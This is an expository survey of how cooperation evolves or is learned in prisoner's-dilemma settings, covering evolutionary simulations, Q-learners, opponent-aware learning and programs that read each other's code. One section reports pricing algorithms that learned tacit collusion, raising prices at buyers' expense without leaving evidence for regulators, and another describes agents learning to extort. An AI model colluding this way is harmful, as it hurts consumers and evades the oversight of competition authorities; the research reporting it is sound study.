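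Repetition changes the result. With a continuation probability of 0.9, a match lasts ten rounds on average, and the row player's expected totals are:

| | Other plays tit for tat | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | 30 | 9 |
| **Always defect** | 14 | 10 |

If a share x of the population plays tit for tat, those players average 9 + 21x and the defectors average 10 + 4x. Tit for tat spreads if x is above 1/17, or about 6%, and dies out below that. With a continuation probability of 0.6, the threshold is 50%. Longer relationships make the threshold much lower but don't remove it, because a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors earns 9 while they earn 10.

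Axelrod and Hamilton showed in 1981 how a few players could get past this barrier. Suppose the newcomers live near each other, perhaps because they are siblings, and each has a share p of its encounters with other newcomers. Each then averages 30p + 9(1 − p), which exceeds the defectors' 10 if p is above 1/21, or just under 5%. If the continuation probability is 0.99, p need only be half a percent. The newcomers can be a tiny part of the population in either case.

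Defectors can't invade tit for tat in the same way. They earn 14 from tit-for-tat players but only 10 from one another, so clustering lowers their average. Tit-for-tat players earn 30 among themselves. Axelrod compared this asymmetry to a ratchet. It suggests that evolution moves towards cooperation and stays there, but the calculation includes only two strategies.

### Why cooperation doesn't stay safe

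Adding a third strategy, unconditional cooperation, is enough to break the ratchet. Like the mice among Maynard Smith and Price's retaliators, unconditional cooperators can increase by chance among tit-for-tat players, since both earn 30. A constant defector earns 50 from each unconditional cooperator, so once unconditional cooperators make up more than 44% of the population, a rare defector averages more than 30 and can invade. For an invader that alternates between defecting and cooperating, the threshold is only 26%.

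Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that every strategy without randomness is open to invasion, which casts doubt on several of Axelrod's conclusions. Suppose mutation keeps producing a few players that defect in the first round and then play tit for tat. An ordinary tit-for-tat player alternates retaliation with them and earns 23.7. A more tolerant player, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, ignores the first defection and earns 27 against them. The tolerant strategy spreads because it does exactly as well as tit for tat in every other encounter.

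Defection is unstable for the same reason. Players that defect first and then play tit for tat always defect against constant defectors and one another, so they can increase by chance in a population of defectors. But they reciprocate cooperation, and once these players make up about 7% of the population, with a continuation probability of 0.9, a lone tit-for-tat player does better than the defectors and can start to spread.

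In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, García and van Veelen (2018) argue that such stepping stones lead out of every equilibrium if the set of possible strategies is unlimited. Populations in their simulations kept moving between equilibria with different amounts of cooperation. García and van Veelen concluded that the agents' cognitive abilities may have little effect on these cycles, and that how mutation produces new strategies matters more.

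Occasional mistakes can make a strategy evolutionarily stable. In *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989), Boyd showed that this happens if the strategy is the best reply to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Mistakes eventually produce all those sequences, so a player that would no longer retaliate ends up earning less. Tit for tat fails the condition because, after a mistake, a player would do better to forgive than to start a round of retaliation. Contrite tit for tat can meet it, but so can constant defection, so mistakes can stabilize either cooperation or defection once it is established.

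### Cycles in simulated evolution

In 1992, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated a population of strategies that cooperated with different probabilities depending on the opponent's last move. At first, strategies close to constant defection spread by exploiting players that cooperated too readily. Once those players were nearly gone, the defectors earned little, and the few remaining tit-for-tat players took over. Tit for tat was necessary for this change, but generous tit for tat then replaced it because the generous version recovered better from errors.

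In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, Nowak and Sigmund (1993) added new mutations and let strategies depend on both players' last moves. Populations cooperated or defected for long periods and switched abruptly between the two. Over time, win-stay, lose-shift did unexpectedly well, partly because it kept unconditional cooperators from spreading.

How much time a population spends cooperating depends heavily on the mutation rate. In *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) simulated populations of 100 players. Players usually compared their payoff with a random member's and tended to copy that member's strategy if it was doing better. Occasionally they mutated by adopting a random strategy instead. One version had only three strategies: constant defection, unconditional cooperation, and generous tit for tat that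 forgave 10% of defections. A player who cooperated gave up 0.7 units of payoff for each unit the other player gained.

At mutation rates below about 0.4%, nearly everyone defected nearly all the time. Generous players sometimes took over, but unconditional cooperators then increased by chance and defectors returned. At rates between about 2.5% and 6%, most players were generous and about 90% of moves were cooperative. Mutation kept adding generous players, which made it easier for them to become numerous enough to spread among defectors. It also kept adding defectors, which helped because unconditional cooperators then always earned less than generous players. At much higher rates, players faced so many random strategies that defection did best.

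A model's results also depend on which strategies it includes. When Tkadlec and colleagues left out unconditional cooperation, the benefit of moderate mutation disappeared. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (2025) proposes principles for choosing strategies, including that they should be unbiased and computationally equivalent. A simulation with a few hand-picked strategies can't establish how easily evolution finds cooperation in general.

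*Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) tested every automaton with one or two states instead of a hand-picked set. The players moved in turn and sometimes made errors. Selection led to a few distinct outcomes. In one, everyone always defected. In another, everyone used grim trigger, which errors soon turn into defection. In another, several cooperative strategies coexisted, and the most common punished a defection once and then tried to cooperate again. Evolution can therefore find cooperation among automata with at most two states, though it does not always do so.

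In *Critical dynamics in the evolution of stochastic strategies*, Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010) let players' probabilities of cooperating evolve, using payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They placed 1,024 players on a grid, where each repeatedly played its eight neighbours. Each player inherited five probabilities, one for the first round with a new opponent and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. All five started at 50%, so the first players chose at random. In each round, a fixed share of players died, and the offspring of successful players replaced them.

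Cooperation evolved when mutation was rare and few players died. If 1% of players died each round, two neighbours could expect to play about 50 rounds together. The typical evolved strategy cooperated 99% of the time after mutual cooperation but only 23% of the time after the opponent had exploited it. More frequent deaths or mutations led to defection, because players were then less likely to meet the kinds of opponent their strategies were adapted to. Cooperation survived more mutation when players remembered two rounds instead of one.

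In the same simulations, mutual defection was rare while nearly everyone cooperated, so the probability of cooperating after it had little effect on payoffs and drifted at random. When defectors invaded, selection pushed that probability back towards a useful value.

Memory appears to matter most in populations divided into groups. Murase (2023) found that when longer-memory strategies were available in such populations, "friendly rivals" dominated. These strategies cooperate with each other but don't let an opponent get ahead. Cooperation then came close to its maximum, even when its benefits were too small to sustain it in an undivided population. Longer memory made much less difference in an undivided population.

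All these simulations assume that the repeated prisoner's dilemma is a fair model of the encounters in which cooperation evolves. *Game theory in biology* questions whether many real organisms play such a game. It gives more weight to partner switching and to pseudo-reciprocity, in which an animal helps another because it benefits from what the other then does in its own interest. Neither requires an animal to punish defection by defecting in return.

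### Relatives and neighbours

Some forms of cooperation need no memory of past moves at all. Suppose that cooperating costs a player c and gives its partner b. Let a be the probability that a cooperator's partner cooperates, and d the probability that a defector's partner does. A cooperator averages ab − c and a defector averages db, so cooperation spreads if (a − d)b is greater than c. Writing r for a − d gives

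rb > c.

This is the form of Hamilton's rule, which William Hamilton published in 1964 to explain why animals help their relatives. Between full siblings, r is 1/2, because a sibling has an even chance of having inherited the same rare gene. A gene for helping siblings can therefore spread if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. An animal doesn't have to know who its siblings are if the young in its nest usually are its siblings.

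*Redefining Fitness* argues that kinship, reciprocity, spatial structure and signals are different ways of raising the same quantity, r, which measures how much more cooperation cooperators receive than defectors do. It is zero when agents are matched at random. Reciprocity raises it through memory, and kinship raises it through inheritance and where relatives live.

*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (2011), by Markus Waibel, Dario Floreano and Laurent Keller, reports an experiment in which small groups of simulated robots searched for food items and pushed them to a wall. A robot that delivered an item could keep the reward or share it with its group. Each robot had a very small neural network, whose connection strengths it inherited from the successful robots of the previous generation. The experimenters varied the costs and benefits of sharing and how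 closely group members were related. Over hundreds of generations, sharing evolved when relatedness exceeded the ratio of cost to benefit, as Hamilton's rule predicts. The rule held even though mutations often affected several aspects of the robots' behaviour at once.

However, a robot that shares in this way is not in a cooperative equilibrium in terms of its own payoff, because it would earn more by keeping the reward. It shares only because selection acts on copies of its genes in other robots. Agents with independent interests would have a reason to stop sharing. The experiment shows that altruism requires little intelligence, but not that rational strangers could maintain the same arrangement.

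Fixed neighbours can protect cooperation among agents that start out unrelated. In *Evolutionary games and spatial chaos* (1992), Nowak and Robert May placed players on a square grid. Each player always cooperated or always defected, and it played against its eight neighbours and a copy of itself. A player scored 1 for mutual cooperation, b for defecting against a cooperator, and 0 otherwise. After each round, every player adopted the strategy of the highest scorer among itself and its neighbours.

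A three-by-three square of cooperators surrounded by defectors grows if b is less than 2. The cooperator in the middle of each side has five cooperating neighbours and earns 6, including 1 from playing a copy of itself. The defector facing it exploits three cooperators and earns 3b, which is less than 6, so it switches to cooperation. All the other defectors touching the square also switch, and the square becomes five by five. None of the cooperators switches, because the central one earns 9 and all the others neighbour it.

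If b is above 1.8, blocks of defectors can also grow among cooperators. Between 1.8 and 2, neither side takes over. The pattern keeps changing, and on average about 32% of the players cooperate. The players don't remember earlier moves or distinguish between opponents.

Whether cooperation survives among fixed neighbours depends on the details of the model. In 1993, Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance showed that cooperation could disappear if players updated their strategies one at a time instead of all at once. Nowak and May, with Sebastian Bonhoeffer, replied that cooperators still survived under many other payoffs. In 2004, Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli found that fixed neighbours often reduce cooperation in the snowdrift game, which has the same structure as the hawk-dove game.

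The energy needed for computation can limit exploitation. In *Tapes Together Strong*, Niklasson (2026) started with random programs in machine code for the Z80, a simple 1970s processor. Programs needed energy to run and copy themselves, and they could steal it. When energy was scarce, stealing destroyed energy that the programs shared, slowed them down and could prevent them from copying themselves reliably. This limited stealing even when programs mixed freely. Self-copying programs emerged, and in several environments they suppressed stealing.

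No one wrote a cooperative strategy for these programs, so evolution found this form of cooperation from a random start. But theft harmed the thief's chances of reproducing, which weakened the incentive to steal. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a defector doesn't depend on its victim in this way.

### Recognising a partner

Agents that move around can still favour suitable partners if they can recognise them. Morozov and Feigel (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation due to opponent-specific responses in Prisoner’s Dilemma*, report high levels of cooperation without assuming relatedness, spatial structure or explicit reciprocity. In their model, an agent's probability of cooperating can differ from one opponent to another, whereas in a conventional model it is the same for every opponent.

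Alexandre Morozov described the results in an interview for Nautilus' *Does Cooperation Beat Cheating After All?* (2026). Two players each got 10 if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 20 and the cooperator got −10. In the conventional model, everyone was defecting after about 500 generations. When responses could differ, groups emerged whose members cooperated with one another and with some other groups but defected against the rest.

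Press coverage understated what this requires. Neuroscience News' *Rethinking the Prisoner's Dilemma*, which draws on a press release from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, reported that cooperation does not require "repeated favors". But according to the paper's abstract, the mechanism "requires consistent opponent recognition during multiple encounters". These are compatible only if the first means that agents needn't return favours. An agent in the model can respond to an opponent's appearance without keeping a record of its moves, but it has to meet opponents more than once and recognise them reliably each time.

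Cooperation may also require some memory. In Rutgers University's *A Rutgers-led study offers a hopeful twist*, Morozov says that agents must "remember who you interacted with and react in the same way". He told Nautilus that an agent's willingness to cooperate depends on appearance "but also on a history of interactions". The model therefore doesn't show that strangers who meet once will cooperate. It still supports the claim that cooperation needs no elaborate reasoning, since even microbes can tell their neighbours apart by chemical signals.

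A cheat that looked like a member of a cooperative group would earn 20 from each member it exploited, while members earned only 10 from one another. Morozov left agents that hide or blur their recognisable features to future research. The mechanism's stability against deception is therefore unknown, and deception is an obvious way for a more intelligent opponent to attack it.

Even without deception, cooperation in the model doesn't last forever. One group becomes dominant, and its members cooperate if they are well disposed to their own kind. Eventually a mutant starts to displace them, and a disorderly transition follows before another group takes over. A group can also spread because others cooperate with it, then collapse because its own members defect against one another. BFHU's *Cooperation Beats Selfishness More Often Than Scientists Thought* shows two simulated populations over 2,000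 generations, one that reached almost total cooperation and another that collapsed into defection.

Agents can also recognise each other by how they behave. *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2017) tested 164 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in populations of 2 to 14. At each step, a player chosen with probability proportional to its score produced a copy, which replaced a randomly chosen player. This continued until all players used the same strategy.

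Strategies trained for high scores were among the best invaders of populations larger than two. In a population of seven, a lone newcomer with no advantage would take over one time in seven, or 14%. The best invader, an evolved automaton with 16 states, took over 25.2% of the time on average. Grim trigger, which needs one bit of memory, took over 24.4% of the time, less than one percentage point below the automaton.

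The strategies that best resisted invasion used a handshake, a fixed opening sequence that identifies others of the same kind. Knight and colleagues trained three automata to take over populations, and two of them developed handshakes that nobody had programmed. One cooperated twice, defected once and then cooperated with any opponent that had done the same. The other cooperated once and defected twice against a copy of itself, then cooperated for the rest of the match. It defected against nearly every strategy that lacked a similar handshake.

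The third automaton, trained with errors in 1% of moves, developed no handshake. A single case can't show that errors were the reason, but an error during the opening could make a partner look like an outsider. An opponent that knew a handshake could also easily imitate it and then defect, although the first of the two automata would retaliate.

More sophisticated agents can recognise cooperative partners without a fixed signal. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) describes an agent that infers other agents' preferences, beliefs and strategies from their actions. It values their payoffs only to the extent that it believes they cooperate in the same way. This agent outcompeted existing automata in simulated evolution. It could also cooperate when every game was different, with no fixed move to copy, and when agents met only once but others could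 observe them. Simple recognition is enough for some kinds of cooperation, but modelling others can help considerably in more varied environments.

### Cooperation within groups and hostility between them

Recognition can also lead agents to cooperate only with their own group. In *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism* (2006), Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod simulated agents on a grid. Each agent had one of four colours and two inherited settings, which determined whether it helped neighbours of its own colour and whether it helped neighbours of other colours. Helping slightly lowered an agent's chance of reproducing and raised the neighbour's chance by three times as much. Agents placed their offspring in adjacent cells. They had no memory, and colour had no direct effect on their chance of reproducing.

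By the end of the simulations, about three quarters of the agents helped only their own colour, compared with the quarter expected if the settings had remained random. An agent's neighbours of the same colour were often its relatives and tended to have the same settings, so help given to them mostly went to other helpers. Neighbours of another colour usually came from a different line of descent. Agents that helped nobody could exploit helpers of their own colour, but groups of such agents grew slowly and lost ground to groups whose members helped each other.

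Hammond and Axelrod's agents can withhold help but never attack, so the model explains favouritism better than violence. Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles included fighting in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007). Each of their agents was either altruistic or selfish towards its own group, and either tolerant of or hostile to other groups. Altruists reduced their own payoffs to benefit their group. Tolerant agents could gain from peaceful dealings with other groups, which hostile agents gave up.

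Agents that were both altruistic and hostile fought for their group. When two groups went to war, the one with more fighters was likely to win, and its descendants replaced members of the losing group. Under conditions that Choi and Bowles thought likely for early humans, neither altruism nor hostility could evolve alone. Altruists lost out to selfish members of their own group, and hostile agents lost the gains from peaceful dealings. The two traits could evolve together because hostility led to wars, and altruism made hostile agents willing to fight in them, which helped their group win.

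The simulated populations spent most of their time in one of two states. Either most agents were altruistic and hostile, and wars were frequent, or most were selfish and tolerant, and the groups were largely at peace. Cooperation within a group therefore doesn't ensure peace between groups. The fighters also weren't in a cooperative equilibrium, since each could have gained by leaving the risks of fighting to others.

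These simulations show that war can sustain altruism under certain assumptions, but cooperation evolved without war among related robots and fixed neighbours. Division between groups also occurs among more intelligent agents. Van Lange and Bergmann (2026), in *Human cooperation is strong among individuals but fragile between groups*, conclude from decades of research that people often cooperate with other individuals but do so much less readily across group boundaries. They attribute this partly to an intuitive mistrust of outsiders, which leads people to favour their own group and so gives the other group real grounds for mistrust in return.

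## Whether trial-and-error learners reach cooperation

Evolution changes a population's strategies by replacing the agents that use them. A learning agent can change its own strategy by repeating actions that have worked well. The simplest learning methods require no understanding of the game, so they offer another test of whether agents can discover cooperation without much intelligence.

### Q-learning in the prisoner's dilemma

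Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, keeps an estimate of how well each move pays. Without memory of earlier rounds, the method repeats three steps:

1. Make the move with the highest estimate, but sometimes explore by trying another.
2. Observe the payoff.
3. Shift the estimate for that move part of the way towards the payoff.

The learning rate, α, determines how far the estimate moves toward the latest payoff. If the estimate for defecting is 2, the payoff is 5 and α is 0.2, the new estimate is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6. The learner doesn't have to know the payoffs in advance, or even that another player exists.

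A learner with memory keeps a separate estimate of each move's value in each situation, such as each combination of moves in the last round. After making a move, it shifts that move's estimate towards the payoff it received plus the best estimate in the next situation, discounted by δ. A move can therefore have a high estimate because of the situation it leads to.

Suppose two memoryless learners play each other. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, and a learner that tries both moves often enough will discover this. Once both mostly defect, defecting earns only about 1, but cooperating earns about 0, so neither switches back.

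Some memoryless learners cooperate anyway. Waltman and Kaymak (2006), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning*, analysed learners that almost never explore and have a learning rate of 1, so each estimate is the last payoff from that move. Suppose both are defecting, which earns each of them 1, and happen to try cooperation in the same round, which earns each of them 3. Both then keep cooperating because their estimate for cooperation is higher. When one eventually tries defecting, it earns 5 while the other earns 0, and both soon return to defection.

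How long such cooperation lasts depends on how the learners explore. Under one common rule, they try a move less often the worse it looks. The pair then nearly always cooperates if the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection is more than twice what a player loses by cooperating with a defector instead of defecting. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the gain is 2 and the loss is 1, so the gain is exactly twice the loss, and the pair cooperates a third of the time. If the learners instead explore by choosing moves at random, they nearly always defect.

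Slow learning can change even that result. In simulations with payoffs of 10, 9, 1 and 0 and random exploration that gradually faded out, 48 of 50 pairs ended up cooperating when the learning rate α was 0.05, and none did when it was 1. This cooperation isn't an equilibrium, since either player could earn more by defecting, and it lasts only because the players' estimates of what they would earn by defecting are wrong.

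Cooperation can be an equilibrium only if players have some memory of past moves, but they still have to learn to cooperate. In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) tested Q-learners with various kinds of memory. All of them learned to play optimally against tit for tat, which never changes its rule. They had more trouble against another learner, whose behaviour changed as it learned and which had no built-in policy to encourage cooperation. Learners did best when they remembered more rounds, stored their estimates in a table instead of a neural network, and explored for longer. According to Waltman and Kaymak, those with no memory always learned to defect.

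*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that a Q-learner playing against a copy of itself can converge to a cooperative policy, even if it keeps exploring.

### Learning from regret

Hart and Mas-Colell describe a different method, regret matching, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*. After each round, a player calculates how much more it would have earned on average if it had made some other move every time it made the move it just played. This difference, if positive, is its regret. The player switches to the other move with a probability proportional to the regret, and otherwise repeats its last move.

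The player must know its own payoffs and everyone's past moves, but not the others' payoffs. With two possible moves, it needs to store only two running averages and the number of rounds. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that if everyone uses this method, the frequencies of the different combinations of moves approach the set of correlated equilibria, though not necessarily any single equilibrium.

A correlated equilibrium isn't necessarily cooperative. The correlated equilibria of the hawk-dove game include the peaceful ownership rule, but also the mixture of hawks and doves in which 16% of encounters are fights. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection. Suppose two players have both cooperated for ten rounds and earned 30 each. Either would have earned 50 by defecting every round if the other had still cooperated, so its average regret is 2 per round and it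 will soon switch to defecting. It then never switches back, because cooperating would have earned less in every round it defected.

The calculation in regret matching assumes that the other player would have made the same moves whatever the learner did. Against tit for tat this is false, because ten defections would have provoked nine in return and earned 14 in total. Because regret matching doesn't predict how the other player will respond, it can't discover the value of reciprocity, however long the players' records are. Other common methods fail similarly. Conitzer and Oesterheld say that in their game, where two agents choose the quality of a service, typical learners that consider only their own payoffs would end up at the worst quality.

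### Pricing algorithms that learned to collude

Q-learners that do take later rounds into account can learn to reward and punish. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms that sold similar products and repeatedly set their prices at the same time. Each firm used a Q-learning algorithm that chose from 15 prices based on both firms' last prices and gave the next period's profit a weight of 0.95. With 225 possible pairs of last prices, each algorithm had 3,375 estimates to learn. The algorithms began by choosing at random and gradually explored less. They didn't communicate, and nobody had instructed them to collude.

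Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of learning rate and exploration. Nearly all the algorithms settled on stable strategies. Their average profits were 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

To see what kept prices high, the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period and then let it return to its own strategy. Each product cost 1 to make, the competitive price was about 1.47, and the monopoly price was about 1.92. When both firms had been charging 1.78, the other firm responded to the cut by lowering its own price to about 1.54. Prices then rose again, usually returning to their earlier level within five to seven periods. Price cuts reduced the discounted profits of the firm that made them by 3% to 4% on average and were unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

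The algorithms never learned grim trigger. With that strategy, a chance price cut while they were still exploring would sooner or later have started a lasting price war. They learned instead to punish briefly and then cooperate again, which is also how the more robust versions of tit for tat deal with errors.

This cooperation between sellers harms buyers and is hard to police, because competition authorities usually act only against explicit agreements and these algorithms leave no evidence of one.

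High prices can result from incomplete exploration rather than collusion. An algorithm that has seldom tried cutting its price against its rival's current strategy may not have learned that a cut would raise its profit. Calvano and colleagues raise this doubt about a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learning firms produced less than the competitive amount and so kept prices up. The effect was largest among algorithms that had no memory and ignored the future. Such algorithms can't punish a rival or be deterred by punishment, so they had probably failed to learn the best strategy.

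Calvano and colleagues tested their own algorithms for the same failure. Without memory, the algorithms priced almost competitively. When the algorithms gave the future a weight of only 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, and 12% could have come from rounding the competitive price up to the nearest price allowed. In the setting the researchers examined most closely, the two algorithms' final strategies were best replies to each other in about half the sessions, and the average loss from not playing a best reply was just 0.2%.

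The objection is stronger where the algorithms explored least, because best replies were much less common there and profits were still high. But the average loss never exceeded 1.2%, and the algorithms punished price cuts in every setting. This punishment is hard to explain as an oversight, because an algorithm that had merely failed to discover price cuts would have no reason to punish one.

A more practical limitation is that learning is slow. With a moderate amount of exploration, it took an average of 850,000 periods, or about eight years if firms changed their prices every five minutes, although profits began to rise much earlier. Training in advance helps only partly, because each pair develops its own way of coordinating. When trained algorithms were paired with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original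 learning time.

Adding more firms reduced collusion but did not end it. The profit gain was 64% with three firms and 56% with four. Collusion weakened most when a firm entered and left the market at random, which brought the gain below 60% and made many price cuts profitable.

These algorithms needed one period of memory, some weight on future payoffs and an enormous amount of trial and error. They had no model of their rivals' aims or reasoning.

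### When fighting or teamwork is the harder skill

A pricing algorithm can cooperate or defect just by choosing a price. In many real conflicts, agents also have to learn how to attack or how to work together. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) studied this in two simple video games in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. Their agents used Q-learning, with a small neural network estimating the value of each action from an image of the agent's surroundings.

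In the first game, Gathering, two agents collect apples worth one point each. They can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Hits earn no points, but removing the other agent leaves the attacker alone with the apples. The agents learned to attack more when apples were scarce or when removal lasted longer.

In Wolfpack, two agents play wolves chasing prey. When one catches it, every wolf nearby scores, and the reward is larger if both are there. The agents hunted together more when this bonus was larger. Some pairs met first and then hunted together, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

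Leibo and colleagues then compared two sizes of neural network. Agents with the larger network were more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. In a summary for general readers, *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (2017), they add that the difference in Gathering held no matter how scarce the apples were.

They argue that the larger network made it easier to learn whichever behaviour was harder. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but to attack it has to track a moving target. In Wolfpack, a wolf hunting alone only has to follow the prey, while a wolf hunting with a partner also has to keep track of that partner. The larger network therefore helped cooperation only where cooperating was harder to learn.

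Agents that gave more weight to the future defected more in both games. In Gathering, this is probably because an attack benefits the attacker only later, when it has the apples to itself. Agents that learned from a larger store of recent experience defected less in both games. In Gathering, the extra experience seems to have improved agents' dodging more than their aim, and in Wolfpack, it gave them more opportunity to learn to coordinate.

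Simple learners also came to hunt together in a simulation that Tsutsui and colleagues published in *eLife* in 2024. However, these hunters had little conflict of interest, so they had to learn to coordinate but not to resist a temptation to cheat.

### Learners that allow for each other's learning

All these agents treat the others as part of their environment and do not account for how their own behaviour affects what the others learn. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced a method that accounts for this effect, "learning with opponent-learning awareness" (LOLA).

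Let V₁(s₁, s₂) be the first player's payoff when the two players use strategies s₁ and s₂. An ordinary learner makes small changes to s₁ that would raise this payoff if s₂ stayed the same. A learner using LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) makes changes that raise V₁(s₁, s₂ + Δs₂), where Δs₂ is the change the other player is about to make to improve its own payoff. Δs₂ depends on s₁. If the first player rewards cooperation and punishes defection, the other learns to cooperate more, which raises the payoff that LOLA maximizes. Two LOLA learners can therefore learn to reciprocate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

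Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, point out that methods for calculating the other player's next update require rigid assumptions about how that player learns. These methods also become inconsistent when both players use them, because each treats the other as a simpler learner than it is. Later methods avoided this calculation by letting a slow learner observe many updates of a fast one, but their designers had to divide the agents into "naive" learners and "meta-learners" beforehand.

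Weis and colleagues at Google removed both requirements. They trained small neural networks on a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. Each learner played half its matches against another learner and half against random strategies based only on the previous round. Nobody told it which kind of opponent it faced, so it had to work this out from the opponent's moves and adapt during the match. This adaptation is called in-context learning. The network itself changes only in training between matches.

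The learners came to cooperate with each other under two different training methods. They ended up defecting if the researchers identified the opponent at the start, or if they trained only against other learners. Cooperation thus depended on having to infer what kind of opponent they faced.

Weis and colleagues traced the cause in three stages. They first trained an agent against only the random strategies, and it learned to identify its opponent and play a best reply within the match. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, exploiting the way it adapted to push it into cooperating on unequal terms. Finally, they trained two of these extorting agents against each other, and both became more cooperative.

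Press and Dyson's extorters never reach cooperation with each other, because their fixed rules don't let either one yield. The Google agents respond to pressure during a match by cooperating more, and training strengthens that response because mutual cooperation gives both agents higher rewards.

The agents needed to remember the match and infer how an opponent behaves, but they learned to make that inference during training. They still depended on the researchers to supply varied opponents. One of the two training methods also gave less reliable results. Two extorters trained against each other with this method at first moved towards cooperation, but in some runs they fell back into defection.

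Cooperation may also depend partly on the players' limited ability to count, as in Neyman's theorem. Every match lasted exactly 100 rounds, which Weis and colleagues consider close enough to an endless game for networks this small. A larger network that could reliably recognise the last round might learn to defect in it.

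## Cooperation in a single encounter between programs that can read each other

Reciprocity needs a later round in which to reward or punish, so it can't sustain cooperation between players who meet only once. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 showed that computer programs can cooperate without later rounds if each can read the other's code before it moves. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) developed the idea into a general theory. Each player submits a program, which receives the text of the other player's program and then chooses a move. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, in which no player would gain by submitting a different one.

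Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two charitable funds that each use an AI system to spend a final $10,000. Each fund values a dollar spent fighting global warming at 2 units and a dollar spent cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both clean their streets, each fund gets 30,000 units, and if both fight global warming, each gets 40,000. But either fund would get 50,000 by cleaning its streets while the other fought global warming, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. The funds might publish their code because donors demand it, and each program could then make its decision depend on the other's code.

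### Comparing texts

The simplest program that achieves cooperation has one rule: if the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise, defect. With the usual payoffs, the row player earns:

| | Other matches texts | Other always defects | Other always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Match texts** | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| **Always defect** | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| **Always cooperate** | 0 | 0 | 3 |

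If both players submit the text-matching program, both earn 3. A player that submits anything else faces defection and earns at most 1, so neither gains by changing. The program only has to compare two files, and doesn't predict anything or even work out what the other program does.

Text-matching also avoids two problems that reciprocity has in evolution. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors earns less than they do, but a lone text-matcher earns the same as they do and gains an advantage once it meets a copy. Some evolved strategies recognise each other by handshakes, which a defector can imitate. To pass as a text-matcher, a defector would need the same text, which would make it a text-matcher too.

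The weakness is that the texts must match exactly. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that changing a comment is enough to cause defection, even though comments don't affect what a program does. In episode *49* of Daniel Filan's podcast (2026), Caspar Oesterheld, who has worked extensively on these games, gave two other examples: an extra space, and a programmer who writes "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise, cooperate". Players who can talk beforehand can agree on a text, but the two charities' programs would still differ because each needs code for its own causes.

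Programs that compare text more loosely are easy to fool. Filan described a tournament in which many programs cooperated with any opponent whose code contained a phrase promising cooperation. Oesterheld recalled an earlier tournament and thought its winner had included the expected words but defected anyway.

Tennenholtz proved that text-matching can sustain many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. His result resembles the folk theorem for repeated games, except that it covers only payoffs the players could reach by choosing their moves independently. The unequal arrangement with average payoffs of 1.5 and 4 is therefore possible here too, and mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so the players still have to agree on which equilibrium to aim for.

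### Proving that the other program will cooperate

A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. An obvious method is to run the other program and copy its move, but if both programs do this, each run starts another and neither program ever finishes.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot that avoids this by reasoning about the other program instead of running it. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

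When FairBot meets a copy of itself, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection seem consistent with its rule. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that the copies cooperate. The theorem is that if a formal system of arithmetic can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If there is a proof of P, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. This follows from FairBot's code, so the system can prove it. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P, and both copies find the proof and cooperate.

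The same argument works for versions of FairBot written in different programming languages. It also works for some other programs, such as PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot therefore defects against unconditional cooperators, whose spread undermines reciprocity in evolutionary models.

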